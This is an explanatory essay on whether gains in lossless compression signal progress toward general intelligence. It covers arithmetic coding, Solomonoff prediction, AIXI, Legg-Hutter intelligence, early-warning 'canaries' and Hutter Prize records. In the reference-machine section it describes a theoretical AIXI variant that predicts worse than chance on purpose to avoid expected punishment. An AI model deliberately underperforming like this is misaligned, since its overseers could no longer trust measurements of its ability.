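# Is Progress in Data Compression a Sign of Progress Toward General Intelligence?

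## What do compression measures measure, and what would make one a warning sign?

Data compression stores data in fewer bits. Lossless compression, as in a zip file, lets a decoder recover the original exactly, and the number of bits in the compressed version is the data's code length. Since Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948, engineers have treated compression and prediction as nearly the same problem, because a program that can predict what comes next in a file needs few bits to encode it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next piece of text, so anyone can score them as compressors.

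Some researchers go further and treat the score as a measure of intelligence. If they are right, compression gains might be an early warning of general intelligence, the ability to learn and succeed at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Writers on AI forecasting call such a warning sign a "canary", after the birds miners took underground to detect bad air.

### From probabilities to bits

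Suppose a model predicts a text one symbol at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next symbol. If the symbol that appears had probability p, it takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a symbol with probability one half takes one bit, one quarter takes two, and one in a thousand takes about ten. A nearly certain symbol takes almost none. For example, four symbols in a row with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.8 take 1 + 2 + 0.15 + 0.32 = 3.47 bits.

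A code that gives each symbol its own string of ones and zeros must use at least one bit per symbol, even for a symbol whose ideal length is 0.15 bits. *Arithmetic coding*, a set of notes from the Stanford Data Compression Class, illustrates this with a source of two letters, one of which appears 90% of the time. The ideal average is 0.47 bits per letter, but a letter-by-letter code needs a full bit. Coding the letters in blocks of five reduces the average to 0.48 bits per letter, but the table of codewords grows exponentially with block length. For ordinary computer bytes, a table for blocks of five would have about a trillion entries.

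Arithmetic coding doesn't need the table. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one per possible symbol, each as wide as that symbol's probability. It keeps the slice for the symbol that occurred, then divides that slice in the same way for the next symbol, repeating until the message ends. In the example above, the interval shrinks from width 1 to 0.5, then 0.125, 0.1125 and finally 0.09, the product of the four probabilities. The encoder then writes down, in binary, a number inside the final interval. Narrow intervals take more digits than wide ones; for a width of 0.09, five always suffice. A decoder with the same model makes the same divisions and recovers each symbol by checking which slice contains the number.

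Five digits is more than the ideal of 3.47, but the excess stays below 2 bits however long the message is. Murray (2010) points out in *Compressing streams* that this is 2 bits on a whole file, which may be millions of bits long. The coding step is therefore already close to perfect, and such compressors differ in the model that supplies the probabilities. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) likewise states that compression with language models depends almost entirely on the quality of their predictions.

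A compressor can also be used to generate data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) turned gzip, an everyday file compressor, into a generator by treating a continuation as probable if it added few bits to the compressed file. They had both gzip and Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), complete half-finished images. Neither produced coherent pictures, though gzip's were much noisier.

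### Loss, bits per character and the floor

Prediction loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each symbol. For the four symbols above, it is 3.47 / 4, or 0.87 bits. Machine-learning papers often use natural logarithms and report the same quantity in nats (0.60), or convert it into perplexity, the effective number of choices the model faced at each step (about 1.8). Training on text adjusts a model's parameters to reduce this loss, so it is training in compression even if nobody makes a compressed file. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) notes that the loss alone gives a good estimate of how large the compressed file would be.

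Comparing losses between models takes care because models divide text into different units. Most use tokens, chunks of text that often span several characters, and each developer chooses its own set. Dividing the total code length by the number of characters puts models on the same scale. For example, a model that uses 4 bits per token, with tokens averaging four characters, uses 1 bit per character. It compresses better than a model that uses 3 bits per token, with tokens averaging two characters, which uses 1.5 bits per character.

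The choice of tokens still affects the result. Delétang and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia text, first with single characters and then with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. The switch improved compression for a model with 200,000 parameters, from 22.9% of the original file size to 19.3%, but worsened it for one with 38 million parameters, from 6.4% to 9.0%. Small differences between two models' scores may therefore reflect engineering choices like this one.

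According to Murray, a code for English based only on letter frequencies needs 4.11 bits per character, and one based on letter-pair frequencies needs about 3.8. Shannon estimated English at about 2 bits per character in 1948 and about 1 in 1951. Longer repeated phrases, grammar and knowledge of the subject have to account for the difference between the letter-based codes and Shannon's estimates.

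Shannon was estimating the entropy of English. The entropy of a source, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), is the average code length that a predictor with the true probabilities would achieve, and no lossless code can beat it on average. A model with imperfect probabilities produces a longer code on average. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the excess redundancy, and only this part of the code length depends on the model. Nobody knows the exact entropy of English text, so we can't tell from a model's loss how much it has left to learn.

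The average also weights each regularity by how often it helps compress the data. Pan and colleagues trained models of increasing size on data in which some facts recurred far more often than others. Loss fell first on the most common facts, and larger models learned the rarer ones. A rare piece of knowledge may matter a great deal to someone using the model but barely change the average.

### Whether to count the model

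Entropy describes a source of data. The corresponding measure for a single string is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The Hutter Prize pays people to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and its *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* illustrates the idea with the digits of π. A thousand of them look random, and a compressor that relies on digit frequencies would need about 3,300 bits to encode them, but a short program can print them all. Kolmogorov complexity captures such hidden regularity and underlies Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction. No program can compute it for every string, but real compressors give upper bounds on it.

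Such a bound usually comes from a two-part code, whose total length is L(M) + log₂(1/P(X|M)) for data X and model M. The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the length of the data once the decoder has the model. The contest's page describes two extremes. A model that contains the whole file leaves nothing else to encode but is as long as the file, while a model that assigns every file the same probability is tiny but saves nothing. Useful models lie in between and are fairly short but greatly shorten the encoding of the data.

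With large language models, the decision to count the first part changes everything. Delétang and colleagues measured both ways on the same gigabyte of Wikipedia:

| Compressor | Compressed size, model not counted | Compressed size, model counted |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Small language model (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla's parameters fill about 140 gigabytes, so counting them makes the "compressed" version about 140 times the size of the original. The added size would matter less with more text, but it would take terabytes of text to make it negligible.

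The contest's organisers count the decompressor because otherwise a competitor could hide the text inside it, or train a huge network on the whole internet, including the test text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges that, strictly, the parameters should count toward the total, but it uses pretrained models to compress outside texts. A fair but very slow compromise is to start with an untrained model that learns from the file as it compresses it. The decoder repeats the same training, so only the training program counts.

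Both measures have drawbacks as warning signs. Raw loss is easy to track, but it can look better than it should if the test text leaked into the training data. The full two-part total, which adds the size of the model to the size of the compressed data, resists cheating, but on any file of manageable size it ranks a capable model like Chinchilla far below gzip.

### Four claims that sound like one

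Enthusiasts for compression often slide between four different claims about intelligence.

The boldest claim is that good enough compression *is* intelligence. The contest's page asserts that "Lossless compression implies AI", and that a program able to compress Wikipedia better than humans can would amount to what most people would call artificial general intelligence. But the same page defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and it adds a theory of decision-making to turn predictions into actions, so even the strongest advocates of compression treat it as one component of intelligence.

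A more modest claim is that intelligence *requires* compression, because acting well requires predicting well, and predicting well is equivalent to compressing well. This is easier to accept, but we can't use it to predict when general intelligence will arrive, because meeting a requirement doesn't guarantee the result. For example, writing a novel requires literacy, but most literate people never write one.

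*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* claims that models with shorter code lengths also score higher on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use as a stand-in for ability. Even a perfect correlation would give no advance warning if compression and benchmark scores improved at the same time.

Only the claim that gains in compression come *before* general intelligence, and signal that it is coming, would make compression a warning sign. This claim does not follow from the other three. The identity claim even counts against it, because if human-level compression simply is general intelligence, then reaching it leaves no time to prepare. A defender can reasonably answer that compression is a gradual measure, and that the distance still to go is the warning. But that requires knowing what level of compression corresponds to general intelligence and how fast compression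 is improving.

### Earlier proposals for canaries

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed a list of canaries in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, reprints the article in full and argues with it paragraph by paragraph. Etzioni named four developments:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems
- self-driving cars at human level
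- AI doctors able to handle a wide range of tasks and unexpected circumstances
- success on limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what "it" refers to in a sentence

Etzioni ruled out the full Turing test as a warning sign, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, because passing it would mean human-level AI had already arrived. He also ruled out victories at Go because people had done most of the work of framing the problem.

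In an interview that October, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni said of GPT-3, the leading language model of the day, that computing the probability of the next word over a huge amount of text did not amount to reading or understanding it. On that view, a falling prediction loss is not a canary either. But a reader commented under the forum post that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor and also a next-word predictor, had raised the best language-model score on "it" puzzles from 63% to 71%, with humans at about 92%. This complicates Etzioni's view, because better prediction was already improving scores on one of his own canaries.

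The forum post mainly objects to Etzioni's expectation of "ample time" between the first collapse and human-level AI. It argues that an AI able to do a doctor's whole job would already be close to general intelligence, and that preparation might take many years. This objection seems right, at least for the more demanding items on the list.

Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), took the word "canary" from Etzioni and tried to replace one person's intuition with a procedure. Unlike an ordinary marker of progress, a canary has to indicate that a specific, transformative development may be coming. The development they chose was AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant tasks. They drew on interviews with 25 experts about what deep learning could not do. Most of the experts worked in machine learning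 and computer science, but some came from fields such as animal cognition and philosophy. Cremer and Whittlestone treated each limitation as a milestone, drew a map with an arrow wherever progress on one milestone would make progress on another more likely, and picked out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows.

Two milestones stood out: symbol-like representations (abstract, separable descriptions of the input) and flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new settings. Cremer and Whittlestone call the result preliminary because they drew the map themselves, without the panel of experts their method calls for. None of the milestones is a compression or prediction score. Compression is relevant only indirectly, because they reason that a flexible memory needs compact representations to store.

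Reaching one of their canaries makes other abilities possible. A shorter code length is only a measurement and doesn't make anything possible by itself. It could still be a warning sign, as the miners' canary was, because gas affected the bird before it affected the miners. But a proponent has to argue from how code length has changed alongside ability, because a map of which abilities depend on which would not support the case.

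### Five tests

If a compression measure tracks ability, models with shorter code lengths should do better on a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and this relation should hold across different tokenizers, training data and test texts. If it holds only within one family of similar models, it is weak evidence about a new kind of system.

A warning sign also has to move early enough for people to act on it. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024; chapter first published in 2021) acknowledges that the idea of early warning signs assumes a time lag, and that some milestones might set off very rapid progress. How much time is enough depends on the planned response. A month may be enough to postpone a product launch but would be too short to write a law.

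A compression measure can give a false alarm if code lengths drop for reasons unrelated to general ability, for instance because a model has memorised the test text. It can also miss a rise in ability that barely moves the score, which could happen if the gains came from training after the text-prediction stage. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather put slightly too much effort into monitoring false positives than miss a major development, so they suggest a low threshold. That is sensible for a single milestone, but a score that improves slightly every year would trigger a warning every year, and people would stop listening. Somebody therefore has to say in advance what size or speed of improvement would count as a warning sign.

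Finally, people may be able to game a compression score, because it is a fixed target. Another comment under *Response to Oren Etzioni* cites Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it, and argues that a fixed set of puzzles is easier to game than questioning by a skilled examiner. Requiring exact recovery of the file and counting the decompressor's full size prevent the crudest tricks, but developers usually leave out the decompressor's size when they report loss figures for large models.

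## Why would better compression mean more intelligence?

Predicting one file well takes no general ability, since a program can store the file. The theoretical case for compression therefore starts from the harder task of predicting data from any source that a computer could simulate, without knowing in advance which source it is. Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal solution in the 1960s and 1970s. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist the Hutter Prize is named after, extended it from predicting to acting, and he and Shane Legg turned the result into a numerical definition of intelligence.

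### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Most people asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. But Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. This formula and the rule "add 2" fit the four numbers equally well. People choose 10 because they follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler rule, and 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests.

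Solomonoff replaced the vague word "simpler" with program length. He treated every possible predictor as a computer program and gave a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The ideal prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. As data come in, the programs that predicted them well gain influence over that average.

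Delétang and colleagues show in a few lines why this works. The mixture of all programs assigns data x the probability

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

where the sum runs over every programmable predictor q, and q(x) is the probability that q gave to the data. No term is negative, so S(x) is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about code length:

log₂(1/S(x)) ≤ log₂(1/q(x)) + ℓ(q)

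The left side is the number of bits the mixture needs to encode the data, which is at most ℓ(q) more than q needs, however long the data are. If an 8,000-bit program gives the true probabilities of some source, then over a million symbols the mixture uses at most 0.008 more bits per symbol than someone who knew that program from the start, and over a billion symbols at most 0.000008 more.

The same inequality limits the number of mistakes. If a program generates a sequence of zeros and ones without randomness, it gives that sequence probability 1, so the mixture's total code length is at most the length of the program. Whenever the mixture gives the wrong bit the higher probability, the bit that occurs has a probability of at most one half, so encoding it takes at least one bit. The number of mistakes therefore can't exceed the length of the shortest program for the sequence, which is the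 sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. For sources with some randomness, the limit applies to the total expected waste in bits. In both cases, the ideal predictor's total error is limited in proportion to the complexity of the source.

### From prediction to action

Legg and Hutter start by defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, the same definition the Hutter Prize page uses. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, but a clever player would notice if they were biased and change strategy.

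An agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward we should expect it to collect there. Legg and Hutter cap the total that any environment can pay at 1. They then add up the agent's value over all computable environments, using Solomonoff's weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments get more weight. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.001. A specialist that scores 1.0 in the most complex environment and 0.1 in each of the other two gets a weighted total of about 0.04. A generalist that scores 0.6 in each of the two simpler ones and zero in the third gets about 0.23. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that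 keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

Memory and foresight also raise an agent's score. In another of their examples, an agent at a playground can rest for a small reward or climb a slide for none. Sliding down afterwards gives 16 times the reward of resting for that step. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs deliberately, while one that looks two steps ahead does.

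The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. At each step, it weights every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (Franz, 2015) describes AIXI as Solomonoff's predictor combined with the Bellman equation, the standard formula for valuing a choice by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows.

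AIXI learns only in its prediction half. The other half is a fixed calculation that uses the predictions. Franz concludes that compression is the core of the problem, and that progress in general compression is progress toward general intelligence.

That conclusion depends on AIXI having unlimited time to compute. The rules of chess fit into a short program, so a machine can predict perfectly which positions are legal and who has won, but choosing a good move still takes a great deal of search or skill. Conversely, as Legg and Hutter note, an extremely complex environment can still be easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. A finite agent can therefore act better or worse than its ability to compress its observations would suggest.

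### An ideal that nobody can compute

Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, no one can run Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI, or calculate anyone's exact score. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition does a different job from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people check for a large number of them. Likewise, one could test an agent on a sample of environments, and replace Kolmogorov complexity with a version due to Leonid Levin that computers can calculate:

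Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ of running time)

Under this measure, a program that takes twice as long counts as one bit longer.

There are also working approximations. Franz describes one by Hutter and colleagues that learned to play games including Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, without game-specific programming. But Franz doubts that the method can go beyond sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones, because the number of possibilities to consider grows too fast.

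Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. Their proof uses an agent that looks up AIXI's first k actions in a table and then acts arbitrarily, which works because rewards far in the future count for little. Such a table exists, but no general procedure can fill it in, so the proof doesn't show how to build the agent.

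I find the reply about definitions convincing as far as it goes. An unreachable ideal can still tell us what counts as better.

 It can't tell us how far a real system still has to go, though, and a warning sign depends on that distance.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, but this matters little for prediction in the long run. Any universal computer (one that can run every possible program) can imitate any other using a translator of fixed length. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, switching computers changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most 1,000 bits, so Solomonoff's predictor can make at most about 1,000 more mistakes. That many mistakes is negligible over a billion symbols, but the limit guarantees nothing about the first few hundred.

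Leike and Hutter show that the choice of reference computer can determine how an agent behaves. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. On a suitably chosen reference computer, this environment has a very short program and so gets about half of the total weight. AIXI then does nothing, unless it expects almost no reward from doing nothing. It never discovers its mistake, because the punishing environment and the normal one produce identical observations until the agent tries something else.

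The Legg-Hutter score depends heavily on the choice of reference computer. An AIXI built on one reference computer can score close to the minimum under another, and any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, gets nearly the maximum score under some reference computer. Leike and Hutter also describe a version of AIXI that predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than flipping a coin. It predicts badly because it plans far ahead and avoids guesses that it expects to bring punishment. If it cares only about the next reward, it predicts well.

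Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference computer can change the ranking of agents. They proposed allowing only simple computers, and expected the choice among those to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the computers in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt looked for a stable ranking of computers by how easily they imitate each other, but no such ranking exists. Requiring short translators to some standard computer still leaves the standard to be chosen. It may not exclude the bad cases either, because a computer that punishes disobedience unless the expected reward falls below one in a thousand can run an ordinary computer's programs with only about ten extra bits.

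Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. BayesExp, an agent that does this, eventually does well on average over time, whatever the reference computer. However, it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

These results cast much more doubt on the step from prediction to action than on the theory of prediction. Changing the reference computer alters Solomonoff's guarantee by only a constant, but no similar guarantee connects good prediction to a high score for achieving goals. AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it never tries.

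### Powerful predictors cannot be simple

Solomonoff's formula fits on one line. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that no predictor that computers can run is both similarly short and nearly as powerful, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

In the paper, a predictor "learns" a sequence of bits if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each bit it predicts, so the predictor is always wrong. This program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor, so a predictor 1,000 bits long must fail on some sequence with a complexity of about 1,000 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also shows that a predictor with complexity only slightly above n can do this.

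A second theorem limits how much mathematics can help find such predictors. Above a certain complexity, nobody can prove that a particular predictor has this power. Legg puts this threshold on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

This may matter less in practice, because the theorem requires success on every sequence up to a given complexity, including ones designed to defeat the predictor. Simple predictors can still learn many complicated sequences. For example, a program that always predicts zero will eventually succeed on a long random string followed by endless zeros.

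The sequences that require complex predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence whose first n symbols take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, for all large n. It runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts with the first one that matches the data. After only 100 symbols, this takes roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. So a short predictor exists for data from any process that could feasibly run, but it is far too slow to use.

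Franz argues from an estimate of the human genome's size that the algorithm for general intelligence must be simple. Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 715 megabytes, less than some large commercial software, and only a small part of that concerns the brain. This argument is compatible with Legg's, although the two seem to conflict. Even a small fraction of 715 megabytes is millions of bits, and people can't learn every sequence of even modest complexity. A short program can also become a large, capable predictor by learning from data, as when a short training program produces a language model with billions of parameters.

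Legg's theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that one elegant formula will suddenly let us predict everything well. But it doesn't make it less plausible that a simple learning method, with enough data and computing power, could become very good at predicting the world we live in.

### What finite models can do

Delétang and colleagues tested how far a real predictor's ability extends beyond the kind of data it learned from. They prepared a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech from audiobooks. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes, and the language models had to compress each piece without any memory of the others. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size, without counting the model:

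| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, on uncut data | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG (made for images) | – | 58.5% | – |
| FLAC (made for audio) | – | – | 30.3% |
| Wikipedia-only model, 200,000 parameters | 30.9% | 194.0% | 146.6% |
| Wikipedia-only model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 43.4% | 16.4% |

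Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, compressed data better than both specialised formats. It could pick up the regularities of an unfamiliar kind of data from a 2,048-byte piece, which is some evidence of the generality the theory is about.

A better score on text can come with less general ability. Of the two small models, which were trained only on Wikipedia, the larger compressed text much better than the smaller, but it was worse on images and much worse on speech, where it more than doubled the size of the data. The large models differed from the small ones in both size and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made them more general.

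As with text, including the model's size reverses the result. Llama 2's 14 gigabytes of parameters raise its compressed size for images from 53.4% to 1,453.4% of the original. Compressing the parameters with ordinary tools hardly helps, since gzip reduced those of a smaller model only to 92% of their original size. The term ℓ(q) in Solomonoff's inequality is the length of the predictor, and when it is 14 gigabytes, the inequality guarantees nothing useful about a gigabyte of data. The large models' results here come from experiment and could not have been predicted from the inequality alone.

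### Turning a compressor back into a predictor

Delétang and colleagues turned gzip into a generator by giving each possible next symbol a weight of 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits that symbol adds to the compressed file. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) observe in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that language models built from compressors predict poorly compared with leading language models, even though compressors built from language models compete with the best compressors.

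Part of the reason is that gzip is a weak compressor. Even a perfect conversion would give a predictor with gzip's code length, which on Wikipedia is about four times Chinchilla's. The conversion also loses accuracy at every step. Compressed lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the weights are powers of two. If the true probabilities of two symbols are 0.6 and 0.4, the closest available ratio is two to one, and the mismatch adds about 0.014 bits per symbol to the code length.

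Mazor and colleagues found that a better conversion exists for compressors that preserve order, even when all the programs involved have to be fast. "Fast" here means polynomial time: the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A compressor preserves order if, whenever one text comes before another in dictionary order, its compressed version also comes first. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out its slices in order.

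Their main theorem has two halves:

- From a fast next-token predictor, one can build a fast order-preserving compressor whose average code length exceeds the predictor's total loss by at most 2 bits.
- From a fast order-preserving compressor, one can build a fast next-token predictor whose total loss is no greater than the compressor's average code length.

The first half uses arithmetic coding, whose overhead accounts for the 2 bits. The second half feeds random bits to the decompressor. A text that compresses to 20 bits comes out with a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, so texts with short codes are likely outputs. To predict the next token, we need the share of random inputs that lead to texts with a given beginning. All texts that begin with "the cat" sit next to each other in dictionary order. Because the compressor preserves order, the random inputs that lead to them also form one continuous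 block. A program can find the two ends of the block quickly by repeatedly halving the search range, and the block's size gives the probability of that beginning. The probability of "sat" as the next word is then the size of the block for "the cat sat" divided by the size of the block for "the cat".

If order isn't preserved, the relevant inputs could be scattered among an astronomical number of others. Mazor and colleagues prove that this can make prediction impossible for fast programs, if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can use one to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast program can tell from a truly random one.

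Their counterexample is a source that picks a random seed of, say, 1,000 bits, stretches it to 2,000 bits, and outputs the stretched string followed by the seed. A compressor can store only the seed and recompute the rest, so it needs 1,000 bits, the theoretical minimum. A predictor working from left to right processes the 2,000 random-looking bits first and can't do noticeably better than guessing. Its loss exceeds the minimum by about 1,000 bits or more, and the excess grows in proportion to the seed's length.

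The order of the data causes this problem. If the seed came first, a predictor could use 1,000 bits to encode it and then calculate every remaining bit. Natural text is unlikely to contain anything so extreme, but it has milder cases, such as an answer that appears before the facts that explain it.

### Do one-way functions exist?

If they don't, the separation largely disappears. Mazor and colleagues show that one could then turn any fast, near-optimal compressor into a fast predictor that is almost as good, with a small extra error, at least for sources that a fast program can generate. (Strictly, this requires ruling out even functions that are hard to reverse only at infinitely many input lengths.)

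As of December 2026, nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that they don't. Mazor and colleagues describe their existence as widely conjectured, and much of modern cryptography depends on it. A proof that they exist would also settle the open question of whether P = NP, by showing that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026, a few weeks after the paper's date. It held that the time needed to find values that make a logical formula true grows exponentially in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced refutations, and Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler one followed within about a month. According to *OpenAI-KI widerlegt Exponential Time Hypothesis*,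 in the German newspaper FAZ, at least some encryption would have been extremely hard to break if the hypothesis had been true.

The refutation doesn't rule out one-way functions. They require only that no polynomial-time program can reverse them on typical inputs, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential time and still be far slower than polynomial time. For example, 2 to the power √n grows more slowly than an exponential, but for n = 10,000 it is still about 10³⁰. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) also notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that refuting the hypothesis would not prove that P equals NP. It is reasonable to be slightly less confident in unproved claims of hardness after a prominent one has failed, but the assumption behind the counterexample has not been refuted.

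### What a shorter code says about a finite system

Language models that predict data well can also compress it well, even when computing power is limited. The reverse is less reliable, because a very small compressed file shows that someone found regularities in the data, but those regularities may not help predict what comes next. When both figures are available, low prediction loss is therefore better evidence of predictive ability than a small file from an unknown type of compressor.

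The step to intelligence is harder because Solomonoff's guarantee covers all computable sources at once, while a loss figure usually covers one collection of text. Franz proposed a measure that would come closer to the theory. The tester runs every program up to some length L for a limited time and collects the output strings. The compressor then searches for a short program for each string, and its score is the share of the possible saving it achieves. If the shortest program for a 1,000-bit string is 100 bits long and the compressor finds one of 400 bits, it has saved 600 of a possible 900 bits and scores 67%. Once the average score approaches 100%, the tester raises L and repeats the process.

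This test is appealing as a warning sign because it covers many unrelated kinds of regularity and its best achievable score is known. But the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, and at L = 40 there are already about two trillion, so the test could only use very simple strings. A developer could also pass it by storing the answers in a table. Some regularities also can't reasonably be found from the data alone. Franz's example is π, whose first few digits may not contain enough information to identify it without some knowledge of geometry.

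So the mathematics supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a real system with a lower loss on some kind of data predicts that kind of data better. It may also predict other things better, but that depends on the model and its training, as the contrast between Chinchilla and the small Wikipedia models shows. Its ability to use its predictions to achieve goals depends on how it explores and plans, which the loss doesn't measure.

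## What have twenty years of compression contests shown?

Since 2006, the Hutter Prize has paid people to compress the same Wikipedia text into fewer bytes, on the premise that better compression takes smarter programs. Its records cover the entire rise of modern language models. If progress in compression gave early warning of general intelligence, we would expect to see some noticeable sign of it in those records.

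Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist whose program set the contest's starting score, proposed text compression as a test for AI in 1999, before the prize existed. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), he argued that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. A perfect model of text would give the right probabilities to transcripts of conversations, so it could compare the possible replies to a question and answer as a person would. But this argument applies only to ideal compression, and it gives no reason to expect that a program 1% closer to the ideal will be noticeably better at conversation.

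### The rules

Contestants submit a compressor and a self-extracting archive, which is a program that recreates the file exactly with no other input. Their score is the total size of the two. The file was at first enwik8, the first 100 MB of a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2006. Since 2020 it has been enwik9, the first gigabyte of the same snapshot.

The Hutter Prize rules limit each program to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, and they ban GPUs, the chips that most AI developers use. Each program must finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on a standard speed test. On one of the official machines, T is about 1,427, so the time limit is about 49 hours.

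A winner receives €500,000 × (L − S)/L, where L is the old record and S the new one, if the improvement is at least 1%. Winners must publish their source code. Their programs may fail on every file except enwik9, so the contest doesn't test generality directly. The organisers expect programs that learn the regularities of English from the file to beat programs full of hand-written rules, and to work on other text too.

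### The records

According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record for enwik8 fell 16.6%, from 18.32 MB in March 2006 to 15.28 MB in November 2017, or about 1.5% a year. The record for enwik9 fell 5.0%, from 116.67 MB in July 2019 to 110.79 MB in September 2024, or about 1% a year. That is the latest record listed, and the next winner needs a total below 109.69 MB.

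Nobody won the Hutter Prize between May 2009 and November 2017. In those years, neural networks became the standard method for image and speech recognition, a program beat the best human Go players, and researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Between 2019 and 2024, language models went from writing passable paragraphs to writing working software, while the enwik9 record fell from 0.93 to 0.89 bits per character.

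Marcus Hutter predicted roughly this pace in the Hutter Prize FAQ, where he expects "at most a 1% improvement per year for the next 20 years or so". The forecast has been about right for compression so far, but anyone who had used it to forecast progress in AI would have been badly wrong.

The prize formula probably explains some of the slowness. All four awards for enwik9 were for improvements of 1.04% to 1.59%, just above the minimum, and contestants gain nothing by waiting to submit a larger improvement. But the formula can't explain an eight-year gap. The contest's results also gave no warning of the largest advance in AI since the contest began.

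### How the winning programs work

The winning programs predict the file one bit at a time, using many small models. Each model uses a different context, such as the last few letters, the previous word, an open bracket or the current column of a table, to estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1.

A mixer then combines the estimates. It converts each probability to odds, raises the odds to a power (the model's weight) and multiplies the results. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is a 1, or odds of 9 to 1, and another gives 0.8, or 4 to 1. If both weights are 1, the combined odds are 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973. If the bit is a 1, encoding it takes 0.04 bits, compared with 0.15 using the first model alone.

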